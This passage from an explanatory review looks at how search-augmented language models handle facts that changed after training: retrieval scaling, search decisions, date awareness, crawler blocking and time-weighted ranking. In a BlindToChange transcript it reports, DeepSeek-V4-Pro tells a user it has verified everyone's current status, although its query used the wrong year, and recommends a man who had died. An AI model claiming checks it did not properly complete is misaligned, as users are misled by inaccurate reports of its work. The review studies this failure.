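The choice of passages probably matters more. Pandey searched a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia and accepted a passage if it contained the answer's text. Such a small sample must have lacked most of the articles the questions were about, yet 76% of the questions had a match. Many of the matching passages presumably mentioned the right name or year in an unrelated context. Removing the worst-scoring 15% of passages did not change the results, but removing so few would not help much if far more than 15% were unsuitable. About a quarter of the 7B model's failures were refusals, which are sensible when a passage doesn't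 support any answer.

The study is better evidence of the harm a poor passage can do. When the passages came from an ordinary search, which seldom found the answer, the 7B model got wrong 51% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory. Telling a 3B model to use the passages only if they helped made almost no difference. This harm falls mainly on old facts, because a model has few correct answers about new ones to lose. Poor retrieval could therefore narrow a small model's recency gap just by making its answers about old facts worse.

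*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with good retrieval came close to larger ones at answering questions from cited research papers. Larger models were still better at complex reasoning, and long or noisy input hurt the small models more.

### How the value of retrieval changes with size

Singh and colleagues could vary size and training separately because they trained their own models, with 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They described the effect of retrieval with a formula, given here without its scaling constants:

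L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · N^(−δ) · (D/N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR)

N is the number of weights, D the amount of training text and R the size of the collection the model can search. L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. P is the loss without retrieval, and the rest of the formula is the reduction from retrieval. The researchers fitted C, δ, ζ and η separately for each set of questions.

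If δ is positive, smaller models gain more. On Natural Questions it was 0.60, so a model with a tenth of the weights would gain about four times as much (10^0.60 ≈ 4) from the same collection, if both models had the same amount of training text per weight. The value of ζ was 0.26, so a model with a tenth as much training text per weight would gain about 1.8 times as much. Both values were positive on seven of the nine question sets, all except CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, which depend more on everyday reasoning.

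When the researchers measured accuracy instead of probability, the pattern reversed. On all six multiple-choice sets they could analyse this way, larger models and models with more training gained more from retrieval.

Both results can hold because a model picks the option it gives the highest probability, even if that probability is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that retrieval raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 0.01 to 0.04 and its probability for a wrong one from 0.02 to 0.06. The right answer is four times as likely as before, but the model still chooses the wrong one. In a larger model, the right answer might rise only from 0.20 to 0.30 while a wrong one stays at 0.25, which is a smaller relative improvement but changes the model's choice from wrong to right.

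Accuracy is the more relevant measure for somebody who wants correct answers, and the larger models do better on it. But the evidence comes from science and common-sense questions. Singh and colleagues had to leave their two sets of short factual questions, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, out of the accuracy analysis because the models' exact-match scores hardly varied.

The study also estimated how much training retrieval can replace. Once a model had about five training tokens per weight, adding one token to the searchable collection lowered the loss by more than adding one token of training. This comparison does not apply to news. The collections held web text that the models had not seen, but no text about later events, and a model cannot learn who won last week's election from more training on old text.

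*LiveSearchBench* does test models on facts from after their training. With RAG, the 14B version of Qwen2.5 scored about 10 points higher than the 3B version on the 2025 facts, compared with about 4 points higher from memory, as expected if larger models read better. But the gain with RAG was more than 16 points on the 2021 facts. The recency gap with RAG was 20.2 points at 3B, 17.9 at 7B and 26.2 at 14B, so the largest model answered questions about new facts better than the smallest, but without bringing those answers closer to the accuracy of its answers about older facts.

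### Whether instruction tuning helps

Developers first train a base model to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it further on a curated set of requests and good responses, as *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) describes. This could help with retrieval, which requires a model to follow directions such as "answer from these documents" or to write a search command in a fixed format.

*LiveSearchBench* reports in its summary that "larger, instruction-tuned models" make partial gains on new facts. However, it directly compares base and instruction-tuned models only for Search-R1, which trains a model to reason and search, and the base models did better there.

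| Search-R1 accuracy (%) | 2021 facts, from base | 2021 facts, from instruction-tuned | 2025 facts, from base | 2025 facts, from instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 44.9 | 35.2 | 18.8 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0 | 33.1 | 21.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 47.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.8 | 49.2 | 28.4 | 27.7 |

On the 2025 facts, the differences are mostly too small to matter with 300 questions. They do not show that instruction tuning hurts, but they give no sign that it helps. The instruction-tuned versions had smaller recency gaps in all four pairs only because they lost more on the old facts than on the 2025 facts. The instruction-tuned Llama3.2-3B, for example, had a gap of 18.9 points instead of 26.1, though it did worse on both batches.

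The comparison is also weak evidence about base models without search training, because both versions went through Search-R1's training before the test. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) tracked the two kinds of model during training for a similar system. The instruction-tuned model was ahead at first, but the base model then caught up or overtook it. Instruction tuning may give a model an early advantage that later search training makes unnecessary. *LiveSearchBench* used only instruction-tuned models for the methods that relied on prompting alone, because they follow prompts better, so it doesn't measure how much instruction tuning helped with those methods.

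### Thirteen models on changing facts

Hu and colleagues tested more recent and much larger models on a collection they call TREKBench-Wild. Its 144 questions come from three existing sets:

- 49 are from FreshQA and combine several facts, at least one of which changes quickly.
- 31 are time-sensitive English questions from InfoDeepSeek, a set designed to require several searches.
- 64 are about fast-changing facts and come from SealQA. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEALQA*, chose questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results.

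The table gives the share of all 144 questions that each model answered correctly when set to reason at length. The names of the open-weight models include their sizes, but the companies behind the last six models do not publish those models' sizes.

| Model | From memory (%) | With search (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8 | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 | 23.6 |
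| GLM-4.7-Flash-30B | 13.2 | 26.4 | 13.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.3 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0 | 29.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 13.9 | 34.7 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.8 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 51.4 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 29.2 | 50.7 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.4 | 58.3 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 | 21.5 |

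The gain from search depends on more than model size. Within the Qwen3 series, it rose from 4.2 points at 8B to 13.2 at 32B, but was no higher at 235B (12.5). Qwen3.8-27B, from a later series, gained almost twice as much as Qwen3-235B with about a ninth of the weights, although it scored slightly lower without search. This is consistent with newer training improving the use of evidence but not the storage of facts. But being new is evidently not enough either, since Gemma-4-31B is also a recent model and answered only three more of 144 questions correctly with search.

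Reasoning effort can also matter more than model size. GPT-5.4-mini reached 58.3% with search when set to reason at length, while the full GPT-5.4 reached 44.4% without that setting.

The scores from memory are hard to compare because the models' training data ends at different times. OpenAI gives GPT-5.4's cutoff as the end of August 2025, whereas Google gives January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the questions are about 2025, and 26 are about earlier years. GPT-5.4's training data may therefore include more of the answers.

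The open-weight models also used a different search tool, a commercial service called Tavily, while the Claude and GPT models used their own companies' tools. The Gemini models used OpenAI's search because Hu and colleagues needed to see the search results to diagnose errors, and Google's tool does not show them.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B the same tool, GPT-5.4's 30-point lead mostly disappeared, except with OpenAI's search. With Tavily, GPT-5.4 scored 41.0%, which was below its own score from memory, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 40.3%. With Anthropic's search, Qwen3.8-27B led with 47.2% to GPT-5.4's 43.1%. With OpenAI's search, GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4%. GPT-5.4 may be better adapted to OpenAI's tool. It also had direct access to it, while Qwen3.8-27B received only a list of results through another model. Either way, the table doesn't show how much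 of the gap between the open-weight and commercial models is due to size.

With 144 questions, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction. The differences between the Claude models, and between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, are well within that range, but the difference between Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, which both used Tavily, is not.

Hu and colleagues did not test the stronger models that have appeared since, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4. Scale Labs, which ranks AI models, lists Fable 5.1 at 87.2% on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, and both Fable 5.1 and a version of Gemini 4 at about 99% on a set of software engineering tasks. Those scores make better results on TREKBench-Wild likely, but neither test measures how well a model chooses between an old page and a new one.

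## Deciding whether to search, and what to search for

A search agent can choose between an old page and a new one only after running a search that could return the new one. It decides whether to search, and what to search for, using a memory that stops at its training cutoff. It will look for a change only if something indicates that its memory may be out of date.

### Requests that don't mention the change

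*BlindToChange*, the source of the request about the 15-minute city, measures how often agents look for a change without being asked to. Phukan and colleagues tested eight models on 2,078 deaths and 751 ends of terms of office, all taken from Wikidata and dated between February and June 2026. Providers report a cutoff for four of the models, in each case January 2026 or earlier, and don't report one for the other four.

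For each event, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote five requests for recommendations. The requests never name the person, who would have been an obvious suggestion before the event. If the person has died, the request is for someone to do something in the future, such as write a foreword. If the person has left office, the task requires the authority of that office, as the summit pledge does. Each indirect request is paired with a direct question about whether the person is alive or currently holds the post.

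The researchers kept an indirect request in a model's test only if the model had recommended the person all three times without search. This filter should also have removed most events the model had learned about in training. On the remaining requests, a model's accuracy without search is zero by construction, so a correct answer with search on is good evidence that the search made the difference. A model could still pass by leaving the person out by luck, but most of the answers that passed mentioned the person, typically with a note about the death or departure.

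Each model then answered up to 200 requests of each kind with search on. The table shows the results when the models used their providers' own search tools and reasoned at length.

| Accuracy (%) | Deaths, direct question | Deaths, indirect request | Ended terms, direct question | Ended terms, indirect request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 96.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
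| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 | 83.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 34.5 | 89.6 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 91.0 | 74.5 |

The models rarely missed a death when the question was direct. Phukan and colleagues also ran all eight models with a search tool of their own, and across both set-ups, direct accuracy on deaths was at least 96.5% in 13 of the 14 configurations with long reasoning, the exception being MiMo-V2.5-Pro with its provider's tool. When the request was indirect, accuracy with the providers' tools fell by a median of 27.5 percentage points with long reasoning and 40.5 with little or none. The drops for ended terms of office were smaller, at 15 points with long reasoning and 18.7 with little.

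One exception was Qwen3.7-Max with little reasoning, which scored 21.0% on direct questions about deaths and 30.0% on indirect requests. The grading may have contributed, because uncertain or evasive answers to direct questions counted as wrong, while answers to indirect requests only had to avoid recommending the person.

### Searching for everything except the change

The researchers used their own search tool, which let them read every query and result. In this set-up, they gave each model the current date and a knowledge cutoff, and instructed it to search before answering if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. Each model therefore had enough information to infer that its memory was several months old.

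One request was for veteran British artists, famous for drawing landscapes on an iPad, who might accept a new commission. David Hockney would fit, but he died on 11 June 2026. Qwen3.7-Max, reasoning at length, ran four searches. Three were about British artists who make digital landscapes, and the fourth was about Hockney's iPad pictures of the Yorkshire Wolds. The latest dated results covered an auction of those pictures in October 2025. The model recommended Hockney as "in a category of his own". In the same set-up, it had answered correctly when asked directly whether he was alive.

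All four searches were sensible for the request as the user had worded it. Three would have helped a curator who knew nothing about the subject, and the model used the fourth to check that Hockney's work suited the show. None of them could have corrected the model's one error, except by luck.

Failures like this one, in which the agent either didn't search or searched only for other things, made up at least 75% of the failures on deaths in 13 of the 15 configurations that used the shared tool. Results were more mixed for ended terms of office, where the agent never searched directly for the change in a median of 50% of failures. That figure includes cases where a query might have revealed the change indirectly. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because offices change hands routinely.

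Longer reasoning helped almost entirely because it made the agents more likely to run a relevant search. In cases involving deaths, it raised accuracy by an average of 28.1 points, and failures with no relevant search fell by 28.9 points. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 94.5%. With little reasoning, it skipped search on more than half of the requests. With long reasoning, it searched on 97.5% of them and ran a median of 16 queries. Kimi K2.6 scored 78.5% with both little and long reasoning, because it already searched most of the time.

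Claude Opus 4.7 was the least accurate model on these requests about deaths, although it does very well on other tests of search agents. It often failed to search, a weakness that would not show up in tests where the request states what to look for. It ran no search on 68% of the requests with reasoning switched off and on 23% with long reasoning. When it ran at least two searches, it was right 78 to 79% of the time, close to the median of 82% for the other configurations.

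### How often ordinary users would meet this

The filter removed most of the requests, which gives some idea of how much it raises the failure rates. Depending on the model, it kept only 5 to 30% of the candidate requests about deaths and 5 to 46% of those about terms of office. For Claude Opus 4.7, it kept 9% of the requests about deaths, and the model failed on 31% of a sample of these when using Anthropic's search tool and long reasoning. That failure rate corresponds to about 3% of all the requests written about deaths. The true share would be somewhat higher, because the filter also discarded requests for which the model had recommended the dead person in two out of three answers.

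Even the discarded requests were about someone who had recently died or left office, and such requests must be rare in practice. The test also leaves out changes such as closed museums and cancelled trains, which would affect how often users' requests bring out an outdated assumption.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 messages from real users to four models that could search the web. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

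Some of this variation comes from the instructions companies give their models about when to search. Amani and colleagues tested this by swapping instructions between three OpenAI models, using copies that people had extracted from the products and published. The o4-mini model searched in response to 634 of the messages with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to only 140 with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's. The difference between these two models therefore came more from the models themselves than from their instructions.

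Searching more often did not reliably produce better answers. On the 140 messages for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, its factual accuracy averaged 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 without. On the 825 messages for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to search, its average was slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41). All four models scored higher on the messages they answered from memory, and the researchers conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search.

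That conclusion may be too generous for facts that have changed. The messages that a model answers from memory may be easier to answer. The scores also came from an automated judge, which was within one point of human ratings only 67 to 77% of the time. If the judge had no record of a person's recent death, it would not mark down an answer for recommending them.

The agents in the study also took most of the words in their first queries from the user's message and the earlier conversation. In 171,264 conversations that people donated from four chatbot services, the agents condensed long messages into queries of usually fewer than 10 to 15 words. Later queries drew increasingly on the search results and, to a small but growing extent, on the model's memory. Relying on the user's words is usually a sound way to find what they asked for, but if the user doesn't mention Hockney or his health,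 neither is likely to appear in the first query.

### Words that set off a search

A user's wording can also affect whether an agent searches. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about general knowledge the models could be expected to have, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half were about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs as far as the researchers could tell. One asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question let the model answer that there was not enough information.

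The researchers later divided the news questions by whether they contained a word pointing to the present or a recent date, such as "recent", "latest", "today" or a year from 2024 on. The table gives the share of questions for which each model searched. It omits Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the reason given below.

| Share of questions searched (%) | General knowledge | News, all | News, with a time word | News, without one |
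|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 92 | 98 | 82 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1 | 90 | 99 | 77 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 20 | 34 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 64 | 62 | 66 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for nearly all the news questions and almost none of the others, which is close to ideal. This success depended partly on wording, since 58% of the news questions contained a time word, compared with one of the 200 general-knowledge questions. When a question that needed a search had no time word, these two models failed to search about a fifth of the time. Mistral Small almost never searched unless the question contained a time word.

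Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not ask the same question with and without the word, so the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. For example, a question that includes a date may be about a more obviously newsworthy event.

Mistral Small's results also suggest that a model can recognize that it lacks an answer and still not search for it. It failed to search for 152 of the news questions and chose "not enough information" for 90 of those, although it may just choose that option often. When it did search, it was right 38 out of 39 times, so searching could have supplied the answers it lacked.

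The study has serious faults, most of which the researchers found when they checked their own code. They meant to tell every model to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received that instruction. Grok 4 Fast did, along with a stray sentence about extracting data from invoices. GPT-5 mini's high search rate therefore can't be compared with Mistral Small's, but Grok 4 Fast's probably can, since the stray sentence had nothing to do with searching. Grok 4 Fast's rate suggests that the instruction alone doesn't explain why Mistral Small searched so little.

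The code also recorded a search for every answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether or not one had happened, which makes that model's results unusable. For the other four models, the researchers read the code and judged their method of detecting searches plausible, but they had not kept the raw responses that would have confirmed it. They considered the figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku especially doubtful. Some of the answers marked as correct were wrong, and some questions referred to "the article" without saying which one. These last two faults affect search rates less than accuracy.

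The findings fit those of Phukan and colleagues, whose direct questions about offices all contain the word "currently". A request for artists to commission contains no such word and doesn't look like a question about the news.

### Choosing which facts to check

An agent could avoid relying on the user's wording by checking every fact behind its answer. Phukan and colleagues expect that instructing it to do so would help, but that the amount of work would grow quickly. Most of the facts that matter never appear in the answer. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to plan five days in Normandy, it included the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. The itinerary assumed the museum was open but didn't say so. An agent would first have to list such assumptions and then check each one. It would also have to replace every suggestion that failed and check the assumptions behind the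 replacement.

Checking only the facts most likely to have changed would take fewer searches. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) tested whether models can estimate how long an answer will stay correct. They sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer changes, from within an hour to never. For some questions, the class depends on the circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but not between them.

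Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, did best of the six models tested. Given a few examples, it chose the right class for 52% of the questions and came within one class for 79%. A near miss would often be good enough, because an agent whose knowledge is a year out of date should check both answers that change weekly and answers that change monthly.

The same model had more trouble when the right class for a question depended on the circumstances. The researchers gave it each question with two short descriptions of circumstances, which should have led it to choose a different class each time. It was right for 46.7% of the first descriptions and 45.1% of the second, but got both right for only 14.8% of the pairs. If the two results had been independent, it would have got both right for about 21%, the product of the two rates. The shortfall suggests that the model often chose the same class regardless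 of the description.

These scores partly measure agreement with another model, because Llama 3.3 produced the labels by classifying each question 13 times. Six students checked a sample of 240 questions, and their majority view matched the label 76% of the time.

An estimate of how often something changes becomes more useful when combined with the time since the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues used a simple formula for the chance that a fact has changed:

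s = 1 − exp(−ρt)

Here ρ is the average number of changes per year before the cutoff, and t is the number of years since then. For a post that changes hands every four years on average, ρ is 0.25. The formula gives a 22% chance that it has changed after one year and a 39% chance after two.

The formula needs a history of changes, so it scored no better than chance on facts that had never changed before the cutoff. That group includes whether a living person has since died. An agent would need other information to decide when to check those facts. *BlindToChange* included Ed Iskenderian, who made racing car parts and died in February 2026 at 104, and his age alone was a good reason to check. Phukan and colleagues argue that an agent should also weigh how much the answer depends on the fact. For example, a death is unlikely in any given month, but it would rule out inviting that person.

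### Reading doubt from inside the model

The usual measures of a model's confidence are little help in spotting changed facts, but Elbadry and colleagues found a much better signal in the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether a fact had changed. They used 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners, and tested the probe on facts that weren't in its training data.

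The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across six models, the probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93, while the confidence measures averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

The probe can't detect an event that happened after training. It presumably responds to things the model learned earlier that make a change likely, but the study doesn't establish what they are. The rate of past changes explains only part of the result. The probe scored 0.905 on facts with a history of changes, compared with 0.709 for the formula above, and still scored 0.777 on facts with no such history. It also depended little on wording, keeping 91% of its advantage over chance when the researchers removed time words from the questions.

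In a simulation, Elbadry and colleagues checked the 20% of answers that each method scored highest against Wikidata. They caught 63% of the outdated answers using the probe, 49% using the formula, and 45% using a measure of the model's uncertainty about its first word. The checks always returned the right answer, so the simulation shows only how well each method selected answers to check.

A company could build such a probe into its own search agent, but an outside user of a commercial model generally can't see the hidden states. None of the six models had more than 9 billion weights. The probe also scored lower on facts that rarely appeared with a date in a large sample of web text (0.782) than on those that appeared most often (0.945).

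Every question in the study asked who held a particular role. To check a recommendation, the probe would have to score each name the model was about to suggest, together with the right assumption about that person, and nobody has tested that. Even then, the probe would miss some changes. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a drought that drives the animals away from a wildlife reserve. The reserve is still open, so an agent planning a safari could check every fact in its answer and still send the user to the wrong place.

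### What year the model takes it to be

The formula for the chance of a change also depends on today's date. A model that assumes it is still its cutoff year would, in effect, set t to zero and find nothing to check. If it searched anyway, it could put the wrong year in the query. For example, a model asked in 2026 who won a race last year would look up the 2024 winner if it assumed it was still 2025.

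Companies commonly deal with this by stating the date in the instructions that precede a conversation. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* examined how well that works, using two measures: the year a model stated when asked, and the current year implied by its verb tenses. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and given a year well in the future, it should continue with "will". The implied current year was the first year for which present and future forms were at least as likely as past ones.

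In 13 base models, the implied year was on average within about 10 months of the end of the training data. The models evidently learn it from the text they are trained to predict. The stated year becomes consistent only with instruction tuning. For example, OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights gave widely different years depending on the prompt's wording before tuning, but afterward it always gave 2023, the year its training data ended.

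The researchers then gave that model instructions that stated a different year, and repeated this for all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. In a version they had trained with a date in its instructions, the year the model stated matched the new year 94.6% of the time. Its grammar still followed the old year, and the year it implied matched the new one 1.7% of the time.

The 1.7% makes the problem look worse than it would be in practice, where an agent has to adjust by only a year or two. The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the 351 target years could have matched, and about six did. Results for other models varied widely. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights always stated the year it had been given, but its tenses matched for 1.1% of the target years, compared with 53.3% for the version with 27 billion.

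The study did not involve searching, so it can't show that an outdated sense of time leads to bad queries. Some transcripts from *BlindToChange* suggest that it may. When a user wanted guest curators for a show of vintage racing cars, DeepSeek-V4-Pro considered Ed Iskenderian and, unusually, checked whether he was alive. But it searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025 hot rod cams flathead", and the results described his 103rd and 104th birthday celebrations. The model told the user that it had verified everybody's current status, and recommended him as 105 years old and still active.

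The model's instructions included the current date in 2026, but it still put 2025 in the queries for all five people it checked. It made a similar mistake with the German film director Alexander Kluge, who died in March 2026. A query with "2025" in it favours pages from 2025, and no page from that year could have reported either death. The search tool may also have ranked the old pages first for other reasons. But in the same set-up, the model correctly answered the direct question about each man.

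A model's outdated assumption about the date can also affect what it does with search results. In the multiple-choice study, Claude 3.5 Haiku often declined to answer after apparently searching, and in 31 of those 79 cases its explanation referred to a "future" or "fictional" date. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suspect that a fault in their software kept the search results from reaching the final answer. Even so, the model was treating November 2025 as a future date.

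Badly aimed queries of this kind seem to cause only a small share of failures. Phukan and colleagues recorded about 1,000 failures involving deaths with the shared search tool, and the agent had asked directly about the person's status and found no conclusive evidence of the death in only 13 of them. Hu and colleagues, whose questions state what the user wants to know, list a wrong date in the query as one type of error. Of the GPT-5.4 failures they reviewed, 27.8% involved a problem with the query or the search and 88.9% involved a problem with the use of the evidence, with some involving both. If a model's sense of the date does more harm than this, it probably does so by making a check seem unnecessary, which no study has yet measured.

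## Finding and ranking the current page

A search agent can send a good query and still get an outdated answer. Someone first has to publish the news, and a crawler, a program that collects web pages, has to copy it into the search tool's index. Many publishers block AI companies' crawlers. If the subject is new, there may also be few pages about it. Zhou and colleagues gave this explanation for the low scores on single-fact questions in *LiveSearchBench*. Even when the right page is in the index, an older page may match the query better.

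### How much a shorter lag helps

The formula that Elbadry and colleagues applied to a model's memory works for an index too. Written as 1 − exp(−rL), with r for the average number of changes a year and L for the age of the source in years, it gives these illustrative figures for facts that change at random:

| Chance that the source is outdated (%) | 18-month-old memory | 30-day-old index | 1-day-old index |
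|---|---|---|---|
| Fact changes once a week | 100 | 99 | 13 |
| Fact changes once a year | 78 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Fact changes every four years | 31 | 2 | 0.1 |

A month-old index removes most of the risk of an outdated answer for a fact that changes about once a year, but it is hardly better than the model's memory for a fact that changes every week.

A fact can change and then change back. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) lists the changes in who was the world's richest person. Elon Musk held the title at the start of 2024, lost it in January and had it back by June, so a page from New Year's Day was wrong in the spring and right again in the summer. Larry Ellison held it for a single day in September 2025, which an index updated once a week could easily have missed.

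L is also the age of the page the system uses, which can be much older than the index. If an index updated this morning ranks an 18-month-old page first, the chance of an outdated answer about the yearly fact is back to 78%.

There seem to be no published measurements of how long the search tools behind AI models take to pick up a changed page. The nearest evidence comes from *DailyQA* (Cheng and Dou, 2025). Cheng and Dou wrote questions from a week of edits to Wikipedia fact boxes in January 2025, including one about LeBron James's career points total. They kept a question only if a Qwen model with 72 billion weights could answer it from the page's text and an ordinary web search returned that page among its first ten results.

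With web search, Qwen2.5-72B answered 50.2% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was 69.3% when the answer stayed the same after that week and 30.2% when it kept changing. Since the fact box had been enough to answer every question, much of the loss must have come from what the search returned. Slow indexing may be only a small part of it. The correct answer was the value on 19 January 2025, so a page with a newer value was as misleading as a page with an older one.

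### Pages that crawlers may not read

Website owners can publish a text file, robots.txt, that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may read. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier research found that the major AI crawlers generally respect the file. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the files of reputable news sites with those of sites known for misinformation. Of the reputable sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In archived copies from September 2023, the share among reputable sites was 23%.

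Many of these blocks don't directly affect retrieval, because they apply to crawlers that gather training data. Separate crawlers fetch pages when a user asks a question. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* examined the most visited news sites in the US and UK. According to Search Engine Journal, 79% of them blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked at least one retrieval crawler. A site that blocks one retrieval crawler may still admit others. Press Gazette reports that 24 of the 50 biggest sites admitted ChatGPT-User, one of OpenAI's retrieval crawlers, and 32 admitted Perplexity's. FT Strategies, a consultancy owned by the Financial Times, found a larger difference between training and retrieval blocks for OpenAI, with 39 publishers fully blocking its training crawler and 16 its search crawler.

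The Telegraph's head of search optimisation told BuzzStream that publishers block AI crawlers because AI companies send them few readers and won't pay for their content. Blocking may also reduce the number of readers publishers get. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025) estimates that large publishers that blocked AI crawlers had 14% less traffic from real people than they would have had without blocking.

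None of these studies tested whether blocking makes AI answers more outdated. Other sites usually repeat important news, so the loss is probably greatest for news that only one outlet has reported. Some publishers have also sold AI companies access that robots.txt doesn't show. Separately, reputable sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, which could leave a search tool with a worse selection of pages about a recent event. The difference is smaller among sites that enforce a block by refusing to send the page. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites refused two of Anthropic's crawlers in this way.

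### Why a close match can have the wrong date

Retrievers that compare vectors look for texts on the same subject, and an old profile of a mayor is on the same subject as a new one. *TEMPS* (Hassani, Romero and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers don't train the underlying networks to distinguish between periods, and that the training text contains few explicit dates. Phrases such as "earlier this year" are even harder because their meaning depends on when they were written.

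The usual similarity measures also give the same score in both directions, so 2024 is as similar to 2026 as 2026 is to 2024. Chen, Chen and Chen (2026) prove in *DeFuzzRAG* that no rule based only on such a score can always tell which of two dates came first. The proof does not apply to a system that compares both dates with a fixed third date, or to one that uses separate networks for questions and passages, as Lewis and colleagues did.

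Systems outside the proof can still fail in practice. *MRAG* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested three systems with a question about a home-run record. The question asked for the record "before", "as of" or "after" 23 March 1962, and the date in a matching passage varied from 1958 to 1965. All three systems gave the highest score when the passage's year matched the question's. For two of them, "before" and "after" made hardly any difference to the score, even though one of the two read the question and passage together instead of comparing vectors. The third, built on a language model, handled "after" fairly well but not "before".

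To measure the problem, Zhang and colleagues built TempRAGEval, a set of 1,000 questions with gold evidence from a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia. They wrote most of these by changing the date in an existing question without changing its answer. For example, they changed "2019" to "6 May 2021" in "Who is the UK Prime Minister as of 2019?" The answer is still Boris Johnson, but a standard retriever now gave a higher rank to a passage about Nicola Sturgeon, who won re-election in Scotland that month.

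Half of the question set is mostly about well-known subjects such as sports championships. For these questions, the top passage contained the answer 85.8% of the time with the original wording and 54.7% with the rewritten wording. The share with gold evidence ranked first fell from 45.0% to 20.3%. Much of the retriever's apparent skill with dates came from matching dates in the question and the passage. Matching dates doesn't help when someone asks who the mayor is now, because the report of the election gives the election date, not today's.

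### Adding time to the score

One remedy is to score time separately and add it to similarity. Liu and colleagues do this in Chronos, a retrieval system that outperformed ordinary RAG on their changing facts:

score = a × similarity + (1 − a) × exp(−d/τ)

Here d is the number of days between the date attached to a piece of evidence and the period the question asks about, or zero if the date falls within that period. The parameter a is the weight given to similarity, and τ sets how quickly the credit for date falls as d increases. Liu and colleagues used a = 0.75 and τ = 180 days.

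Suppose someone asks on 27 June 2026 who the mayor of Paris is. The table applies the formula to two pages, with invented similarities. The last row shows the old profile after the site's owner corrected a typo, which reset the page's date to 27 June.

| Page | Similarity | Days old | exp(−d/τ) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on Grégoire's election | 0.80 | 90 | 0.607 | 0.752 |
| Profile of Hidalgo as mayor | 0.90 | 720 | 0.018 | 0.680 |
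| The same profile with a new date | 0.90 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.925 |

The profile ranks first by similarity alone. Adding the time term moves the election report ahead of it. The typing correction then returns the profile to first place by a wide margin, even though it still lists the wrong mayor.

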